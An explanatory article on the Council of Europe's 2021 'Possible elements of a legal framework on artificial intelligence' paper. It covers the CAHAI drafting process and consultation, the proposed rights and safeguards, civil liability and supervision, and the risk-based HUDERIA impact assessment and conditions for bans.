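# The Council of Europe's 2021 paper "Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence"

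## Who wrote the paper, and why it asked for a treaty

The Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2021), or the Elements paper, lists in 62 paragraphs what an international treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) could contain. The Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI), a temporary committee that worked from 2019 to 2021, wrote the paper and adopted it at its last meeting. Its successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), then negotiated the treaty, the Framework Convention of 2024.

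The Council of Europe, based in Strasbourg, is an organisation of European states that is separate from the European Union. It has worked on human rights, democracy and the rule of law since 1949, and in 2021 it had 47 members, including Russia, Turkey and the United Kingdom. While the EU can pass laws that apply directly in its member states, the Council of Europe works mainly through treaties, which each state can choose whether to join. The best known of these is the European Convention on Human Rights, which has its own court in Strasbourg. The organisation's decision-making body is the Committee of Ministers, made up of the member states' foreign ministers or their deputies.

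### The committee and its drafting groups

On 11 September 2019 the Committee of Ministers gave CAHAI a mandate to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what its elements might be, on the basis of the Council of Europe's existing standards and after broad consultation. Every member state sent a representative. According to the Council of Europe's *CAHAI* page, the observer states were Canada, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico and the United States. The EU, the UN, the OECD, technology companies, universities and civil society organisations also took part. Gregor Strojin, an adviser to the president of Slovenia's Supreme Court, chaired the committee.

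CAHAI delivered the first half of its task in December 2020 with the Council of Europe's *Feasibility Study*, which contains most of the reasoning behind the later call for a treaty. In early 2021 the full committee told two working groups to prepare the elements of a legal framework. The Council of Europe recorded at the time that the groups were to mark, where they could, which elements suited a binding instrument and which a non-binding one, and to give reasons.

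The Legal Frameworks Group split into seven sub-groups and assembled a mock-up of a treaty, called the "model provisions", to see how the parts would fit together. The Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2021) of a June meeting describes this stage. The Secretariat then turned the results into a draft paper, which the group read in September and again in November. The draft became chapters III to XI. The Policy Development Group wrote chapters XII and XIII, on impact assessment and AI in the public sector.

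### The consultation and the ministers' decision

A third group, for consultations and outreach, ran a public questionnaire from 30 March to 9 May 2021. The Council of Europe's *Consultation on the elements of a legal framework on AI* page says that CAHAI wanted the views of institutions, not individuals, and that the results would not bind the drafters. The questionnaire drew 260 responses, 234 of them from Europe. Civil society supplied 31 per cent, government bodies 28, academia 20 and business 19. *AI policy, message delivered* (2021), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil society group that took part in CAHAI, credits the 31 per cent to awareness-raising by civil society representatives. The respondents were therefore self-selected, and parties with a stake in the result had mobilised some of them.

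The Council of Europe's *Draft analysis of the Multi-Stakeholder Consultation* (2021) reports that some 85 per cent of respondents disagreed that self-regulation by companies is enough to prevent violations of human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and that 74 per cent disagreed that existing legal instruments are enough. The Secretariat, which prepared the analysis with Professor Marc-Antoine Dilhac, read the 74 per cent as support for a new binding instrument. That reading goes further than the answers, since a respondent who finds existing rules insufficient may want better guidelines or national legislation instead.

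Other answers are better evidence. For AI systems with a high risk and a high probability of harm, 52 per cent chose binding law, 29 per cent a ban and 11 per cent a moratorium. Even for low risks with a high probability, 58 per cent chose binding law and 28 per cent self-regulation. Respondents clearly wanted law, but they were not asked outright whether the Council of Europe should write a treaty, and many complained that the format was too rigid.

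The ministers gave priority to a legal framework on AI at their meeting in Hamburg on 21 May 2021, four weeks before the date of the analysis. They asked their deputies to look in particular at a binding "transversal" instrument, meaning a treaty that applies across all sectors, with further binding or non-binding instruments for specific fields. Negotiations were to start by May 2022. The Committee of Ministers repeated the decision in the Council of Europe's *Need for democratic governance of artificial intelligence* (2021), a reply to the organisation's Parliamentary Assembly, which had recommended a binding instrument in October 2020. So when CAHAI recommended a transversal treaty in December 2021, it was endorsing an approach that the ministers it answered to had already favoured.

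### A "grocery list"

CAHAI had no mandate to draft or negotiate a treaty. Strojin told the Legal Frameworks Group in September 2021 that its paper could be no more than a "grocery list" from which the ministers, and the experts who came next, might choose, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2021). Jan Kleijssen, the Council of Europe director responsible for the work, warned the group against negotiating details prematurely. This is why CAHAI "recommends", "considers" or "finds it useful" in the paper that a treaty should include a provision on some subject, but rarely proposes the wording.

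The paper has three parts. Part I gives the background and the case for a treaty in ten paragraphs. Part II (chapters III to XI) lists elements for the binding transversal instrument, from its scope and principles to supervision. Part III (chapters XII and XIII) covers matters that CAHAI thought could go into additional instruments, including HUDERIA, its proposed model for assessing the impact of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

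### The case for a binding treaty

CAHAI granted that AI can promote prosperity and well-being, but held that certain applications may put human rights, democracy and the rule of law at risk. In the Council of Europe study of 2020, it had explained what is distinctive about the technology. A system with an error rate close to zero still harms thousands of people when applied to millions. Many systems are opaque even to their developers, and so many parties help build and run them that it is hard to say who is responsible for a bad outcome. A system that retrains on its own biased decisions can also entrench the bias.

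The next premise is that existing law leaves gaps. CAHAI conceded that "there is no legal vacuum as regards AI regulation", since human rights treaties apply whatever the technology. Its complaint was that general rules are hard to apply to AI and that some necessary rules are missing. The study has several examples:

- Convention 108+, the Council of Europe's modernised data protection treaty, covers only personal data, although systems that run on other data can also harm people. Its protection against automated decisions applies only where a machine decides alone, so a hurried human check may be enough to defeat it.
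- Discrimination law usually protects listed characteristics such as gender or ethnicity. An AI system can sort people into new groups that match none of them, and some of those groups may then consistently pay higher prices.
- No general rule expressly guaranteed human oversight of AI systems, their technical robustness or the explainability of their decisions.
- People can go to court over a breach of their own rights. The equivalent routes for damage to an election or to the legal system were underdeveloped.

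CAHAI thought voluntary codes could not fill these gaps because they depend on the goodwill of those who sign them. Two consultants had reviewed 116 ethics documents for the committee and found that they shared generic principles but differed sharply on how to put them into practice. Transparency was the most common principle, yet it was unclear whether it meant publishing source code, opening training data to audit or something else.

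CAHAI considered binding alternatives to a new treaty. A protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights would have been the strongest statement of commitment, but it was poorly suited to detailed requirements and would have sent technical disputes to an overburdened court. An amendment to Convention 108+ would have brought in the existing network of data protection authorities, but it would have been limited to that treaty's narrow subject, and states had finished revising the text only in 2018.

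CAHAI listed objections to its preferred option too. Detailed obligations might be premature, stifle research and put states off joining, and nobody can compel a government to ratify a treaty it has signed. CAHAI responded by proposing to keep the treaty general and leave the detail to sectoral instruments, which are easier to revise. It did not settle how general the treaty should be. An ordinary convention typically creates concrete rights and duties, while a framework convention sets out broad principles that individuals usually cannot rely on until their own state has legislated. The study treated both as possible, and in the Elements paper CAHAI wrote only of a "legally binding transversal instrument".

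The last premise is that AI developers and the effects of their products cross borders, so CAHAI wanted a treaty that states outside Europe could join if they shared the Council of Europe's standards. It cited as precedents the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, with 66 Parties (states bound by the treaty), and Convention 108, the original data protection treaty, with 55. The Council of Europe had 47 members, so at least 19 Parties to the Budapest Convention and at least 8 to Convention 108 came from outside it. These precedents show that a treaty can attract non-members, but they are weaker evidence that one on AI would. CAHAI had itself warned in 2020 that a treaty without support from observer states and other international actors could fragment the rules further.

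The premise about gaps is the most important of these, and CAHAI qualified it in paragraph 15 of the Elements paper. It recognised the risk of duplicating or even fragmenting existing human rights law, so it advised negotiators to tailor rights and obligations for AI only where "careful examination" had shown that current standards do not give sufficient protection. The Legal Frameworks Group had asked for this emphasis in September, when it told the Secretariat to reword a reference to "new rights" so that it meant reinforcing existing rights and filling gaps.

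Under this test, each proposed right needs its own justification, but CAHAI did not justify them one by one. A duty of human oversight and transparency for systems that use no personal data easily pass, because existing treaties did not clearly cover them. Other items are closer to restating existing law, such as the right to an effective remedy, which is already in Article 13 of the European Convention on Human Rights. CAHAI acknowledged in 2020 that the Strasbourg court might well read some AI-specific protections into existing rights. It argued that people should not have to wait for the right case to reach the court. That is a fair argument for clarity and speed, but it is more modest than the claim that protection is missing.

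### Defence, dual use and national security

In paragraph 6, CAHAI excluded national defence from any instrument on AI, binding or not, because Article 1(d) of the Council of Europe's Statute places defence outside the organisation's remit. The wording differs slightly in the version that went to the ministers, the Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2022), but the meaning is the same.

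The same paragraph leaves open two related questions, dual use (technology with both military and civilian applications) and national security, which includes the work of intelligence services. CAHAI said only that both needed further consideration, given "possible difficulties". The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2021) of the November drafting session describes the difficulties with dual use. Some delegations found it too hard to draw a line between military and civilian use over a system's whole life, and wanted the Committee of Ministers to decide.

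The Statute excludes defence but not national security. In the feasibility study, CAHAI had mentioned national security as a ground for exceptions to particular rights, and only where the exception is lawful and necessary in a democratic society. Under that approach, a security service has to justify each interference, whereas a treaty that did not apply to national security would require no justification. CAHAI left negotiators free to choose either approach. Respondents to the consultation had ranked national security among the riskiest fields, just behind justice and law enforcement.

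### Adoption and dissent

CAHAI adopted the paper unanimously at its sixth and final plenary meeting, held from 30 November to 2 December 2021. The Council of Europe's *Abridged Meeting Report and List of Decisions* (2021) also includes a statement by Russia, then still a member state. Russia asked that chapters XII and XIII be read in line with the preceding chapters, and said the need for a separate instrument on AI in the public sector was "not evident", since the treaty would already cover that sector.

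A month earlier it had taken a harder line, refusing to support the approval of chapter XII or the inclusion of chapter XIII and reserving its position on five other paragraphs, including those on dual use and banned applications. Its point about overlap has some merit, because chapters VII and XIII both deal with public authorities. CAHAI answered in paragraph 54 that risks in the public sector depend heavily on context, so further instruments "may" be useful. Unanimity was easy to reach on these terms, because a government could vote for a list of possible elements and still oppose any of them in the negotiations.

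On 3 December, the day after the meeting closed, four civil society participants responded in ECNL's *Joint Statement on the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)* (2021). AlgorithmWatch, the Conference of International NGOs of the Council of Europe, Global Partners Digital and Homo Digitalis wrote that the recommendations "fall far short of what is needed" and regretted the "clear intention" of many member states to narrow the scope of any future framework and weaken safeguards for people harmed by AI. They also praised the Council of Europe for letting some organisations participate meaningfully, and asked for the same access to the treaty negotiations.

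CAHAI had no power to negotiate, which partly explains why the paper lacks finished safeguards. Some of the paper's vagueness was also deliberate. On civil liability, for instance, members disagreed over whether to shift the burden of proof away from the victim, and the group chose open wording because it was too early to decide.

The mandate does not explain the edits that weakened particular elements. The Council of Europe's report of the September meeting shows that the drafters agreed a committee of the treaty's Parties should "support" its implementation, where the draft had said "oversee". They also preferred the "designation" of national supervisory authorities to their "establishment", though the final text allows for both. In November the group strengthened other elements. It deleted "significant" before "risk" throughout, which widened the paper's reach, and removed the qualifier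 "functional" from the independence of supervisory bodies.

The signatories cited no provisions, and their complaint was as much about what governments intended for the coming negotiations as about the existing text. Outsiders had few ways to check the complaint, because the paper was still marked "restricted" when the statement appeared and the autumn reports name hardly any delegation except Russia's. The final plenary also decided to pass the working groups' material to the successor committee without publishing it.

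## The principles, the duties of private actors, and remedies

The paper's open wording, which civil society groups criticised, begins with the definitions. CAHAI listed, without defining, six terms that a treaty should define as a minimum: "artificial intelligence system", "lifecycle", "AI provider", "AI user", "AI subject" and "unlawful harm". It asked only that the definitions fit those in other AI instruments where possible, and that they be legally precise but abstract enough to still apply as the technology changes.

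The Legal Frameworks Group had gone a little further by June 2021. *Progress Report*, by its co-chairs Valcke and Villa (2021), recorded agreement that a clear and general definition of an AI system was needed, possibly based on the OECD's. In the consultation, CDT Europe, a digital rights group, asked for a broad definition that would include even software that only extracts and organises information from CVs, because errors at that stage still affect the people who decide.

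The lack of a definition of "AI user" causes the most confusion. In paragraph 53, CAHAI distinguished "AI providers" and "AI users" from the members of society whom a system may harm, so "AI user" seems to mean an organisation that applies AI. But in paragraph 58, the "intended users" of a public-sector system include the public, which is closer to everyday speech, where someone who types a question into a chatbot is a user. It is therefore uncertain whether a duty on AI users would fall on a bank or on its customers.

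### The principles for all AI systems

CAHAI divided the principles between two chapters. Chapter IV has human dignity, which CAHAI called the real basis of human rights. Chapter VI adds more practical ones:

- prevention of unlawful harm;
- equal treatment and non-discrimination, both in how developers build a system and in its effects;
- gender equality and the rights of vulnerable people, including children;
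- data governance, which can include checks that data are accurate, secure and representative enough for the system's purpose;
- robustness, safety and cybersecurity;
- transparency, explainability, auditability and accountability;
- the "necessary level" of human oversight;
- freedom to research, design and develop AI, within certain limits and in full compliance with human rights standards.

Several members argued in September that AI applications can be low in risk but never free of it. The group therefore agreed on minimum safeguards for every system and specific provisions for high-risk ones, according to the Council of Europe's report of the meeting. At least the transparency rules also have to apply to every system for a practical reason, since nobody can judge how risky a system is without some information about it. But CAHAI did not specify which of the other principles in chapter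 VI belong to the minimum and which depend on the level of risk. Valcke and Villa gave a list of general principles in June, which they did not present as complete. It includes human oversight and explainability but not data governance or robustness.

CAHAI gave human dignity more content in the Council of Europe study of 2020, where it derived three rules from the idea that people are moral subjects and not objects to score or manipulate. People should know when they are dealing with a machine. They should be able to refuse to deal with one where this could harm their dignity. States should reserve for humans any task that would risk violating dignity if a machine carried it out. The Elements paper includes the first two rules in a changed form in chapter IX, but it omits the third and derives no specific rules from dignity itself.

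The principle on harm became narrower. In 2020 CAHAI wanted states to minimise and prevent physical, psychological, economic, environmental, social and legal harm. A year later it wrote only of "unlawful harm". According to the Council of Europe's report of the November meeting, the drafters found this concept difficult to define and left the task to a future treaty. If harm is unlawful only when it breaks an existing rule, the provision would not help people whom existing law fails to protect, even though CAHAI gave such gaps as a reason for a treaty. For example, it would not help a group that pays higher prices because of traits that discrimination law does not list. Negotiators could avoid this by counting a breach of the treaty's own principles as unlawful.

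Freedom of research is the one principle on the list that protects developers. The Secretariat modelled its proposal on the Oviedo Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on human rights and biomedicine, and attached conditions. According to Valcke and Villa, Parties would have to require a formal ethics review before research began. The Secretariat also wanted them to establish specialised ethics committees, encourage public debate and set up regulatory sandboxes, in which developers test systems under a regulator's supervision. According to the Council of Europe's report, the July plenary found no clear majority on how to regulate research and thought it might be prudent to drop the subject from the treaty. CAHAI then kept the freedom, the sandboxes and the public debate, but left out the ethics committees and the review.

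Two other items caused disagreement in November. One delegation wanted to replace "gender equality" with "equality between men and women", but the Secretariat and Strojin defended the organisation's usual term, and the term stayed. Strojin and Kleijssen urged the group to include sustainability, as the COP26 climate conference was under way in Glasgow, but Russia reserved its position. CAHAI recommended only that negotiators consider sustainability "in a suitable manner", although in 2020 it had listed a right to the protection of the environment.

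### Direct rights or duties on states

A treaty can protect people by giving them rights directly, or by obliging each Party to protect them through its own laws. A person with a direct right may be able to rely on the treaty in court, if the national legal system allows it. If the treaty only places a duty on the state, that person has to wait for legislation, which may differ between countries. In paragraph 17, CAHAI wrote that it would "tend to favour" a combination of the two, "where feasible and necessary", so that Parties would apply the treaty more uniformly.

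In its 2020 study, for example, CAHAI combined a right with a duty. People would have the right to know that they are dealing with an AI system, and states would have to make the organisations that deploy AI tell them. The Elements paper does not pair rights and duties in this way. Chapter IX consists mostly of individual rights, while chapter VI lists subjects for "provisions" that negotiators could write as rights or as duties. Even the rights in chapter IX depend partly on legislation, because the paper leaves national law to settle how people exercise them. Negotiators would have to write these rights in some detail before a court could apply them without further legislation.

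### How the treaty would reach companies

CAHAI wrote that the rules should apply to public and private actors alike (paragraphs 9, 11, 12 and 14). A private actor is a company or other non-state body that develops, designs or applies AI, for itself or on behalf of a public authority. Companies would not owe duties under the treaty itself, because a treaty binds the states that join it. CAHAI explained in 2020 that Council of Europe instruments reach private actors indirectly. Each state has to write the obligations into national law, enforce them, and make sure people have a remedy when a company violates their rights. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this treaty context later affected how the Framework Convention covers public authorities and private actors.

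The protection therefore depends on how precisely a treaty specifies what states must demand of companies. The civil society group Global Partners Digital (GPD, 2021) wanted any rules for business to follow the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies should look for human rights risks in their own operations (due diligence) and help repair harm they cause or contribute to. CAHAI had cited the Guiding Principles in 2020, but it did not mention them in the Elements paper or propose a general duty of due diligence. The nearest equivalent in the paper is its impact assessment for AI systems.

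Public bodies would face stricter rules than private actors. Valcke and Villa reported that the drafters considered the risks higher in the public sector, so chapter VII has extra provisions for law enforcement, the administration of justice and public administration. Because the July plenary preferred to treat public administration in general terms, CAHAI left the details of fields such as health care, education and social benefits to possible sectoral instruments.

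A public authority should not be able to escape these rules by hiring a company. Under paragraph 35, Parties should ensure that private actors working on their behalf comply with the standards on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A November rewording made clear that this duty lies with the Parties. Paragraph 56 is more explicit, because it extends "any provisions" on AI in the public sector to private actors that act on behalf of that sector. But it is in chapter XIII, which covers additional instruments that might not be binding. If negotiators took up only the elements for the main treaty, they would have only the vaguer rule in paragraph 35.

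Online platforms appear in chapter VIII, on democracy. In September the drafters worried about the growing power of a few internet companies and thought that "steps should be taken to combat this phenomenon". In November they added a milder paragraph, asking negotiators to "consider" the role of private entities that help shape the public sphere, because the concentration of economic power and data could undermine democratic processes. CAHAI also wanted negotiators to consider addressing the shaping of public opinion in the treaty, but thought sectoral instruments could deal with micro-targeting, profiling and deepfakes.

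The Secretariat explained that this chapter uses general language because there is no well-established set of principles on democracy to draw on, as there is for human rights. Freedom of expression also makes it harder to define precise duties. CAHAI wanted to protect the free exchange of political information, but a law that forces platforms to control content may restrict that exchange. CDT Europe argued in its consultation response that no law should ever require automated content filtering, because a filter has to examine everything people say and will inevitably make mistakes.

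### Safeguards and exceptions

The safeguards in chapter IX apply to AI systems that make or inform decisions about "the legal rights and other significant interests" of individuals and legal persons, whoever operates the system. Some drafters had objected in September that the phrase "rights and obligations" was too narrow. Chapter VII lists separate safeguards for the public sector.

| Chapter | Safeguard | Exceptions |
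|---|---|---|
| IX | An effective remedy before a national authority, which may be a court | Where the law provides for them and they are necessary and proportionate in a democratic society |
| IX | Being informed that AI plays a part in the decision-making | As above |
| IX | Choosing contact with a human, in addition to or instead of an AI system | As above |
| IX | Knowing that one is interacting with an AI system and not a human | As above |
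| IX | Protection of whistle-blowers, where AI systems could harm human rights, democracy or the rule of law | Legitimate legal limits on disclosure |
| VII | Access to an effective remedy | None |
| VII | Human review of decisions that AI takes or informs | "Competing legitimate overriding grounds" |
| VII | Meaningful information about the role of AI in a decision | "Competing legitimate overriding grounds" |
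| VII | Guarantees in domestic law against arbitrary and abusive practices | None |

The words "or informed" would extend the safeguards to cases where an official approves a computer's recommendation without thinking, which closes the loophole that CAHAI had found in Convention 108+.

CAHAI also offered less than Convention 108+ on explanations. That treaty gives people a right to learn the reasoning behind the processing of their data where the results affect them. Chapter VII offers meaningful information about the *role* of AI, which could amount to no more than a notice that a score counted towards the decision. Explainability is a principle in chapter VI, but no chapter gives individuals a right to an explanation, although the consultation had asked about one. This considerably weakens the right to an effective remedy because, as CAHAI itself noted in 2020, people find it hard to challenge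 a decision when nobody explains how it came about. CDT Europe made the same point about discrimination, saying that remedies would work in practice only if organisations had stronger duties to explain their decisions.

Contact with a human also does not guarantee that a human will review the decision, since an employee may simply read the computer's decision to the customer. Only chapter VII guarantees human review, and only in the public sector. Similarly, the right to know that one is talking to a machine belongs to a list that covers systems used in decisions. A chatbot that only holds a conversation would fall outside chapter IX, although the general transparency principle might cover it. The rule that CAHAI proposed in 2020 applied wherever people might mistake a machine for a human.

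Exceptions are subject to two different tests. The test in chapter IX, familiar from the European Convention on Human Rights, requires a legal basis, necessity and proportionality. Chapter VII allows exceptions on "competing legitimate overriding grounds", which CAHAI did not explain and which could include police secrecy or a supplier's trade secrets. CAHAI called human review a "mandatory right" but applied this less demanding test to it.

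The two chapters also conflict over remedies. The exceptions in chapter IX apply to every right in paragraph 40, including the right to an effective remedy, but chapter VII allows no exceptions to that right. Article 13 of the European Convention on Human Rights has no exception clause either, so a European state that denied people any remedy for a violation of Convention rights would risk breaching that treaty. Parties from outside Europe would not be bound by Article 13.

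### Civil liability

A person harmed by an AI system may want compensation as well as a new decision. According to the Council of Europe's report of their meeting in early June, the drafters agreed that their elements should cover civil but not criminal liability. At the July plenary, some delegations regarded civil liability as a matter for domestic law, while others thought a common framework was necessary and would add value.

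In September, some members wanted to reverse the burden of proof to protect consumers. Normally the person who sues has to prove the case, but with AI the evidence may be in a model that only the company can inspect. Under a reversed burden, the company would have to show that it was not at fault. Other members opposed this, but the meeting report does not record why. A likely objection is that companies would have to pay for harm they did not cause whenever they could not prove their innocence.

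In Chapter X, which is a single paragraph, CAHAI assumed that existing domestic law would generally cover liability, but found it useful to "explore the need" for a common basic approach. It did not address who should pay. CDT Europe had proposed that when a system supports human decisions, the people who decide should be responsible, and that when it acts on its own analysis, those who selected or deployed it should be. The proposal is clear, but it does not mention the developer, who may be the only one able to correct a fault in the model.

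### Supervision

Chapter XI would oblige Parties to ensure effective compliance. CAHAI was more cautious about national supervisory authorities, which it thought "should be considered for inclusion". Some delegations had doubted in June that states would have the money and skilled staff for several authorities, and suggested using existing bodies. Others called the proposals premature and burdensome and preferred to share good and bad practices. CAHAI allowed for both new and existing bodies, but wanted them to have enough staff, resources and expertise.

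The drafters agreed in June that a body supervising AI in the public sector should be independent of that sector, but the final text refers only to independence and impartiality in general. In November the group deleted "functional" before "independence", and Russia reserved its position on the change. Functional independence usually means that a body makes its own decisions even if it belongs to a ministry. The deletion suggests a stronger requirement, but CAHAI still wrote of independence "in performing their functions", so a government could argue that an office inside a ministry is enough.

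CAHAI chose the word "support" over "oversee" to describe the role of the committee of the Parties because the committee's form and powers were still undecided. It proposed no international body to hear individual complaints about breaches of the treaty, so people would have to seek remedies from national authorities. Parties would give each other legal assistance and exchange information.

### An illustration: a bank, a contractor and a platform

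The following three invented cases assume that negotiators put every element of the paper into the treaty and that a state wrote all of them into its law.

Suppose a bank uses AI to score loan applicants and refuses one of them. Nobody has a legal right to a loan, but the refusal probably affects a "significant interest", so chapter IX applies. The bank has to tell the applicant that it used AI and offer contact with a human, and the applicant can challenge the refusal before a national authority. The general principles on discrimination and data governance also apply, and an employee who reports that the model is biased is protected as a whistle-blower. The applicant has no right under the treaty to a human review of the refusal or to an explanation of the score. The text also does not specify who pays if the fault lies in a model the bank bought from another company.

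A city might hire a firm to score people who claim benefits, and cut one claimant's payments after the firm's system marks them as a likely fraudster. CDT Europe reported that such algorithms frequently reduce or deny benefits, and that people with disabilities suffer disproportionately. This claimant has the same rights as the loan applicant, and also the right to human review and to meaningful information about the role of the score. The state has to ensure that the firm complies with the standards. But CAHAI left open whether the claimant should turn to the city or to the firm, and whether the firm's trade secrets are an "overriding" ground for withholding information.

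If a platform ranked political posts and showed a small party's posts to fewer people, the general principles would apply, so the state would have to require some transparency about the ranking. Chapter IX is much less certain to apply. The party could argue that it has a significant interest in reaching voters and that each ranking is a decision about its posts. The argument is weaker for an ordinary reader, who only sees a different selection of posts. Chapter VIII expresses the aim that all parties should have access to democratic processes "in equal conditions", but does not specify what a platform must do. The platform could also invoke freedom of expression for its own choices. Of the three, the small party would have the least idea of what it could demand, although CAHAI had singled out platforms as a possible danger to democracy.

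## Risk classes, bans and the impact assessment

The requirements a treaty would place on the bank, the city and the platform also depend on how risky their AI systems are. In paragraph 5 of the Council of Europe paper, CAHAI recommended a "risk-based approach", in which legal requirements are proportionate to the risk a system poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Every system would have to meet minimum rules, riskier systems would have to meet further requirements, and states could ban applications whose risk is unacceptable.

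The drafters were inconsistent about whether every AI system poses a risk. According to the Council of Europe's report, the Legal Frameworks Group settled on minimum safeguards for every system at its September 2021 meeting, but also agreed there that a legal framework should cover only applications that pose a risk. These decisions are compatible only if every application poses some risk. The Policy Development Group came close to that view in October, when it stressed that any AI system in the public sector raises issues for human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Yet CAHAI wrote in paragraph 32 that some public sector systems present no such risks. In practice the difference may be small, because CAHAI wanted an initial review of every system, so a public authority could not assume that its system was harmless.

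### From the initial review to a risk class

CAHAI described the procedure across chapters V and XII. An initial review determines whether a system needs a full impact assessment (HUDERIA), which is carried out only where there are "clear and objective indications" of relevant risks. The review also provides the basis for the system's first risk class. CAHAI gave "low risk", "high risk" and "unacceptable risk" as examples of classes, whereas in September the drafters had still spoken of low, medium and high. A full HUDERIA may confirm or change the class. The class then determines which further provisions of the treaty apply, but CAHAI did not specify those provisions.

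CAHAI wanted AI systems to be reviewed regularly, and reassessed whenever they were substantially changed or used in a new context or for a new purpose. A translation program, for example, poses little risk when a library uses it for its website, but a mistranslation could decide a case if an immigration office used the same program in asylum interviews.

CAHAI reserved the full assessment for riskier systems because it takes time and resources. The Policy Development Group's working draft of May 2021, published as the Council of Europe's *Human Rights, Democracy and Rule of Law Impact Assessment of AI systems* (2021), had given more detailed reasons. EU data protection law already requires organisations to assess the impact of high-risk data processing. The group had learned from this that companies find such assessments difficult, and that the results are hard to compare when methods differ.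 CAHAI added that it would be "unjustifiably costly and burdensome" to require a HUDERIA that diverged from a country's other supervisory rules.

These are good reasons for an initial filter, but much depends on how well the filter works. CAHAI did not say who should carry out the review or what signs of risk to look for, and recommended only further work on the "indications". The working draft had suggested some indications, including the scale of an application, the way it affects people, and uses such as facial recognition, deepfakes and social networks.

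The developer or the buyer seems most likely to carry out the review, and either would have a financial interest in finding that the risk is low. An unnecessary full assessment wastes money, but it reveals that the risk was low. If the review wrongly clears a system, nobody may look at it closely until the next review or until somebody complains. A supervisory authority could catch some of these mistakes by checking a sample of the cleared systems, but CAHAI did not propose this.

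### The four steps of HUDERIA

In paragraph 50, CAHAI divided the full assessment into four steps:

1. **Risk identification.** The assessors list the relevant risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law.
2. **Impact assessment.** They estimate how likely and how severe the effects would be.
3. **Governance assessment.** They establish who is responsible for reducing the impact, and what part the people affected and other stakeholders play. In the working draft, this step included checking whether people had somewhere to complain.
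4. **Mitigation and evaluation.** They choose measures to reduce the risks and arrange for continuous evaluation.

Paragraph 51 lists many criteria for the second step. Several concern the technology, including the system's autonomy, complexity, explainability, robustness and data quality. Others concern its use, such as its purpose, possible unintended uses, human oversight, the number of people it reaches and whether they are vulnerable. The assessors also consider how likely and extensive the harm is, whether it is reversible, and whether domestic or international law already treats the application as a "red line", meaning that its risk is unacceptable.

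CAHAI did not explain how to combine these criteria. Competent assessors could reasonably disagree about whether a severe harm to one person, such as a facial recognition error that puts someone innocent in prison, is riskier than a small harm to many, such as a pricing algorithm that slightly overcharges a million people. This is a problem because the classification was meant to provide legal certainty, and CAHAI had asked for criteria that were "concrete, clear, and with an objective basis". It thought the treaty might need to include some of the criteria, but did not choose which.

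Paragraph 53 adds that assessors should involve stakeholders, and do so more extensively where the impact is more severe or larger in scale. CAHAI wanted assessors to pay particular attention to outsiders whom the system could harm. The working draft acknowledged that such people may be hard to find, especially when a company deploys the same system worldwide.

### Why the assessment leaves out benefits

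CAHAI did not design HUDERIA to balance positive against negative impacts (paragraph 46). When the Policy Development Group debated this in March 2021, many delegates thought that an impact assessment should primarily identify and reduce risks, according to the Council of Europe's report of the meeting. The group agreed to discuss the benefits of AI elsewhere in its work.

Under the working draft, benefits count only later, when somebody decides whether to use the system. A public authority may then conclude that a legitimate interest justifies restricting a right. The restriction must pass the test of legality, necessity and proportionality that chapter IX also uses. This test is more demanding than weighing benefits against harms. For example, if a system saves a city ten million euros, the saving does not make up for discrimination against some residents.

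One objection is that the same system can both harm and protect human rights. A program that detects cancer early may intrude on patients' privacy and also save their lives, so an assessment that records only the intrusion leaves out part of the program's effect on rights. The working draft recognised that rights can conflict and called for guidance on how to balance them, which CAHAI did not include in the Elements paper. Still, keeping the two stages apart has a practical advantage, because the assessors have to write down the harm before anyone argues that it is worth accepting.

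### Measuring harm to democracy and the rule of law

The lack of established principles on democracy kept the language of chapter VIII general. It also makes harm to democracy hard to assess, and existing impact assessments mostly ignored such harm. The working draft therefore proposed using certain human rights as "proxies". The proxies for democracy included freedom of expression, freedom of assembly, privacy and the right to free elections, and those for the rule of law included the right to a fair trial and access to independent courts.

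The method is to break each right into parts and look for effects on each part. Freedom of assembly, for instance, includes the freedom to organise a protest and to join one spontaneously. If the police use facial recognition at political rallies, some people may stay at home for fear of being identified. This harms their freedom of assembly and also democracy, because fewer people take part in public debate.

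But the harm to individuals may be a poor guide to the harm to institutions. The working draft conceded that small violations of individual rights could accompany major threats to democracy. A system that slightly changes the political news each voter sees may hardly affect any one person's rights, yet could change the result of a close election. According to the Council of Europe's report of the October meeting, the group thought the term "proxies" needed clarification.

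In the final text (paragraph 52), CAHAI dropped the term and made the weaker claim that harm to human rights can "in some situations" indicate harm to democracy or the rule of law. It also told assessors to consider the system's function in a democratic society and its effect on principles such as legality, judicial independence and the prevention of misuse of power. This is an improvement because assessors can now record harm to an institution without first finding a victim, but CAHAI gave them no way to measure that harm.

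### The conditions for a ban

In paragraph 21, CAHAI recommended that a treaty "provide for the possibility" of a full or partial ban or moratorium (a temporary ban) on AI applications with an unacceptable risk. This would be allowed only if the risk had been identified on an objective basis and a careful examination had found no other "feasible and equally efficient" way to reduce it. There would also have to be a review procedure, so that states could lift the ban if the risk fell far enough or suitable safeguards became available.

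The phrase "equally efficient" could make bans either easy or very difficult to justify. If efficiency means only how much of the risk a measure removes, few safeguards are as efficient as a ban, because a ban removes all of it. If efficiency also includes the benefits lost through a ban, a government could nearly always find a safeguard that it considers more efficient. CAHAI did not say which meaning it intended. It also left open whether each state would decide on bans for itself or the Parties would decide together.

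CAHAI applied the same conditions to a moratorium as to a permanent ban, which is odd because a moratorium is most useful while the evidence is still uncertain. The working draft had said that states should consider a precautionary approach where relevant, including possible prohibitions, an idea from the Conference of International NGOs. In the final text, CAHAI left out precaution and wrote instead that prohibitive measures could follow where safeguards were not sufficient (paragraph 49).

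In September the drafters agreed to leave out concrete examples of applications and work on criteria instead. In November they agreed to include two general examples, social scoring and certain uses of biometrics, according to the Council of Europe's report of the meeting. They recognised the targeting of children as an important issue but did not include it.

The biometric example covers some systems that identify or categorise people, or infer their characteristics or emotions, in particular if this leads to mass surveillance. The other covers social scoring that determines access to essential services. CAHAI said both applications "may require particular attention" but did not recommend banning either, and it allowed for "possible legitimate exceptions".

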